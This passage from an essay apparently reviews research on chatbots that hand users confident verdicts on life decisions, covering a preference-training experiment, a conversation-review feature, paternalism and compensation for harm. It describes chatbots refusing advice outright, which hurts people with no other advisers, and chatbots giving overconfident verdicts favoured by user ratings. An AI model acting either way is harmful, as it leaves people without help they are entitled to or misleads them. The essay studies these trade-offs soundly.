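The other method was further training. For each of 6,821 prompts, the researchers paired the original oracular reply with a less oracular one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained the four smaller models to prefer the second. This worked about as well as changing the prompt. However, the replies that became least oracular also got the lowest scores from a program that estimates reply quality. The retrained models' replies included more clarifying questions, for instance, and the program rated these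 lower than immediate answers.

When 198 people compared pairs of replies, those asked which they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. Those asked which would help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. People therefore had only a weak preference for verdicts, and they didn't see the less oracular replies as much more helpful for their own thinking. The researchers did not test whether the replies changed anyone's decisions.

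Commercial pressure probably still favours verdicts. A model trained on users' choices would learn from a steady 54% preference for them, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average.

### Designs without a trial

In July 2026 Anthropic launched a feature that lets people review up to a year of their conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) explains that the feature summarises the topics people bring and the tasks they hand over. It also asks them to reflect on questions such as which task they would still like to do themselves if Claude were quicker at it, and they can discuss these with Claude. Users can also set quiet hours and break reminders, and can dismiss either when it appears. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the feature to the screen-time tools that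 followed worries about social media.

The summary describes sensitive conversations only in general terms and leaves out conversations connected to a health tool. This protects privacy, but someone might see a detailed account of how Claude edits their emails and only a vague one of how they decided to leave their husband. The feature also requires Claude's memory to be turned on, so the people most careful about their privacy may not be able to use it.

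Anthropic reports no trial of whether the feature changes what people do. The nearest evidence comes from the 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues and saw a similar analysis. They rated it 5.98 out of 7 for usefulness, but only 4.83 for making them think more carefully about how they use AI.

Ghosh and colleagues would go further and replace general chatbots with task-specific tools for many uses. They point out that a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer with the assumptions buried in it. A budgeting tool would show the warehouse worker the £10,300 gap between the cost of retraining and their savings, and how moving in with a sister would change it. It would not help them find out whether they wanted to be an electrician. This proposal is also untested, as are simulated older selves that talk about their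 regrets.

### The objection from paternalism

An adult who asks for a verdict may be annoyed to receive a list of considerations. They may already have thought about the question for a year, or they may know that they dither and want someone else to settle it, which Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit consider a reasonable way to use one's freedom. A developer that trains its chatbot to hand the decision back overrules them for their own good. *HumanAgencyBench* accepts a milder version of this point, that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions to a clarifying question.

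More control does not always help people either. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) describes an experiment with an online course in Python programming. Learners who had more choice and information were more motivated and engaged, but did not learn more. The experimenters attributed this to the extra burden of deciding. The warehouse worker may similarly have limited energy after a shift, and might use it better by visiting the college than by answering a chatbot's questions.

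When a chatbot refuses to give advice, people who have nobody else to ask lose the most. Someone deciding whether to resign loses little if a brother in the trade can advise them instead. Without such a contact, they may be told to speak to a qualified careers adviser, find that the next appointment is in six weeks, and resign anyway. A safeguard that only withholds advice could therefore harm the people that ecological rationality is supposed to protect.

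This is a strong objection to refusing, but a weaker one to Ji's demands, which allow a chatbot to be blunt about anything it has good grounds for. The chatbot should tell the worker, even if not asked, that their savings will not last. It has much weaker grounds for predicting that they would be happier as an electrician. If the worker still wants a verdict after hearing this, giving one seems more respectful than asking a fourth clarifying question, provided the chatbot makes clear that the verdict is a guess and explains what it is based on.

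Borchers and colleagues suggest a useful way to examine such cases. They ask who can start, veto or override each decision, rather than whether a system gives people more or less agency overall. With this approach, the worker might let a chatbot choose between two evening courses but keep the decision to resign. The developer would not need to determine in advance which decisions are too important to delegate, because the worker could decide that.

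### Warnings that people stop reading

Existential honesty could easily become just a disclaimer at the bottom of every answer saying that AI cannot know what is right for you. The disclaimer would be true, but people would soon stop noticing it because it would appear under recipes as well as resignation letters. It could also serve mainly to protect the developer from complaints.

Even a more informative warning may do little. One of the ordinary designs in the meal experiment told people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and this worked no better than the explanation alone. Buçinca and colleagues also cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Admitting ignorance might likewise make the rest of the AI's answer sound more trustworthy.

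A warning is more likely to work if it gives the person something to do. Someone who reads "This figure leaves out people who dropped out" can ask the college how many there were, but "outcomes may vary" gives them nothing to follow up. Researchers could test this by showing people one warning or the other and counting how many contact the college. A chatbot could also save its warnings for decisions that are hard to reverse, but it would have to recognise them, and people often start drifting into such decisions with questions that look small.

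### Who would pay for a lost alternative

The worker might resign on a chatbot's advice, run out of money in the third month, drop out and find that the warehouse has filled their old job. Ji makes "industry and institutions" responsible for repairing the harm but leaves open how they should share the cost.

The developer is an obvious candidate to pay, since it controls how confident the chatbot sounds. But a developer that had to pay for every regretted resignation would probably stop its chatbot from discussing careers at all, which would again hurt people with few advisers most. It seems unfair to charge the college or the employer unless the advice came from its own system. Taxpayers could fund retraining for everyone who needs it, but they would then be paying for the overconfidence of a private company's chatbot. A levy on developers, spread across all their users, might avoid the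 worst of these problems, though it would give each company little reason to improve its own chatbot.

Somebody would also have to show that the chatbot changed the worker's decision. A saved conversation shows what it advised, but not what the worker would have done otherwise. Evidence about groups can help a little. Suppose 1,000 similar people receive the answer that simply decides for them and 300 resign, while another 1,000 receive the more careful answer and 200 resign. If the careful answer did not push anyone into resigning, the answer that decides caused 100 of the 300 resignations, but nobody can tell which 100. A fund could pay all 300 people a third of their losses, so a person who lost £12,000 would get £4,000. That would be too little for the 100 who resigned because of the answer, and the other 200 would be paid for losses they would have had anyway.

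The size of the loss is uncertain too, because the warehouse might have closed in the spring. And some people will have come to like the work they drifted into. They have lost an alternative in Ji's sense, but few people would think the developer owed them money.

Second chances that are open to everyone avoid most of these difficulties. A college could refund most of the fee to anyone who leaves in the first six weeks, and an employer could let staff who leave return to their old jobs within three months. Nobody would have to prove that a chatbot misled them, and people who made the mistake unaided would also benefit. The college would sometimes have an empty place and the employer would need temporary cover, so both would need a reason to agree. A large warehouse that is always short of staff might already have one.
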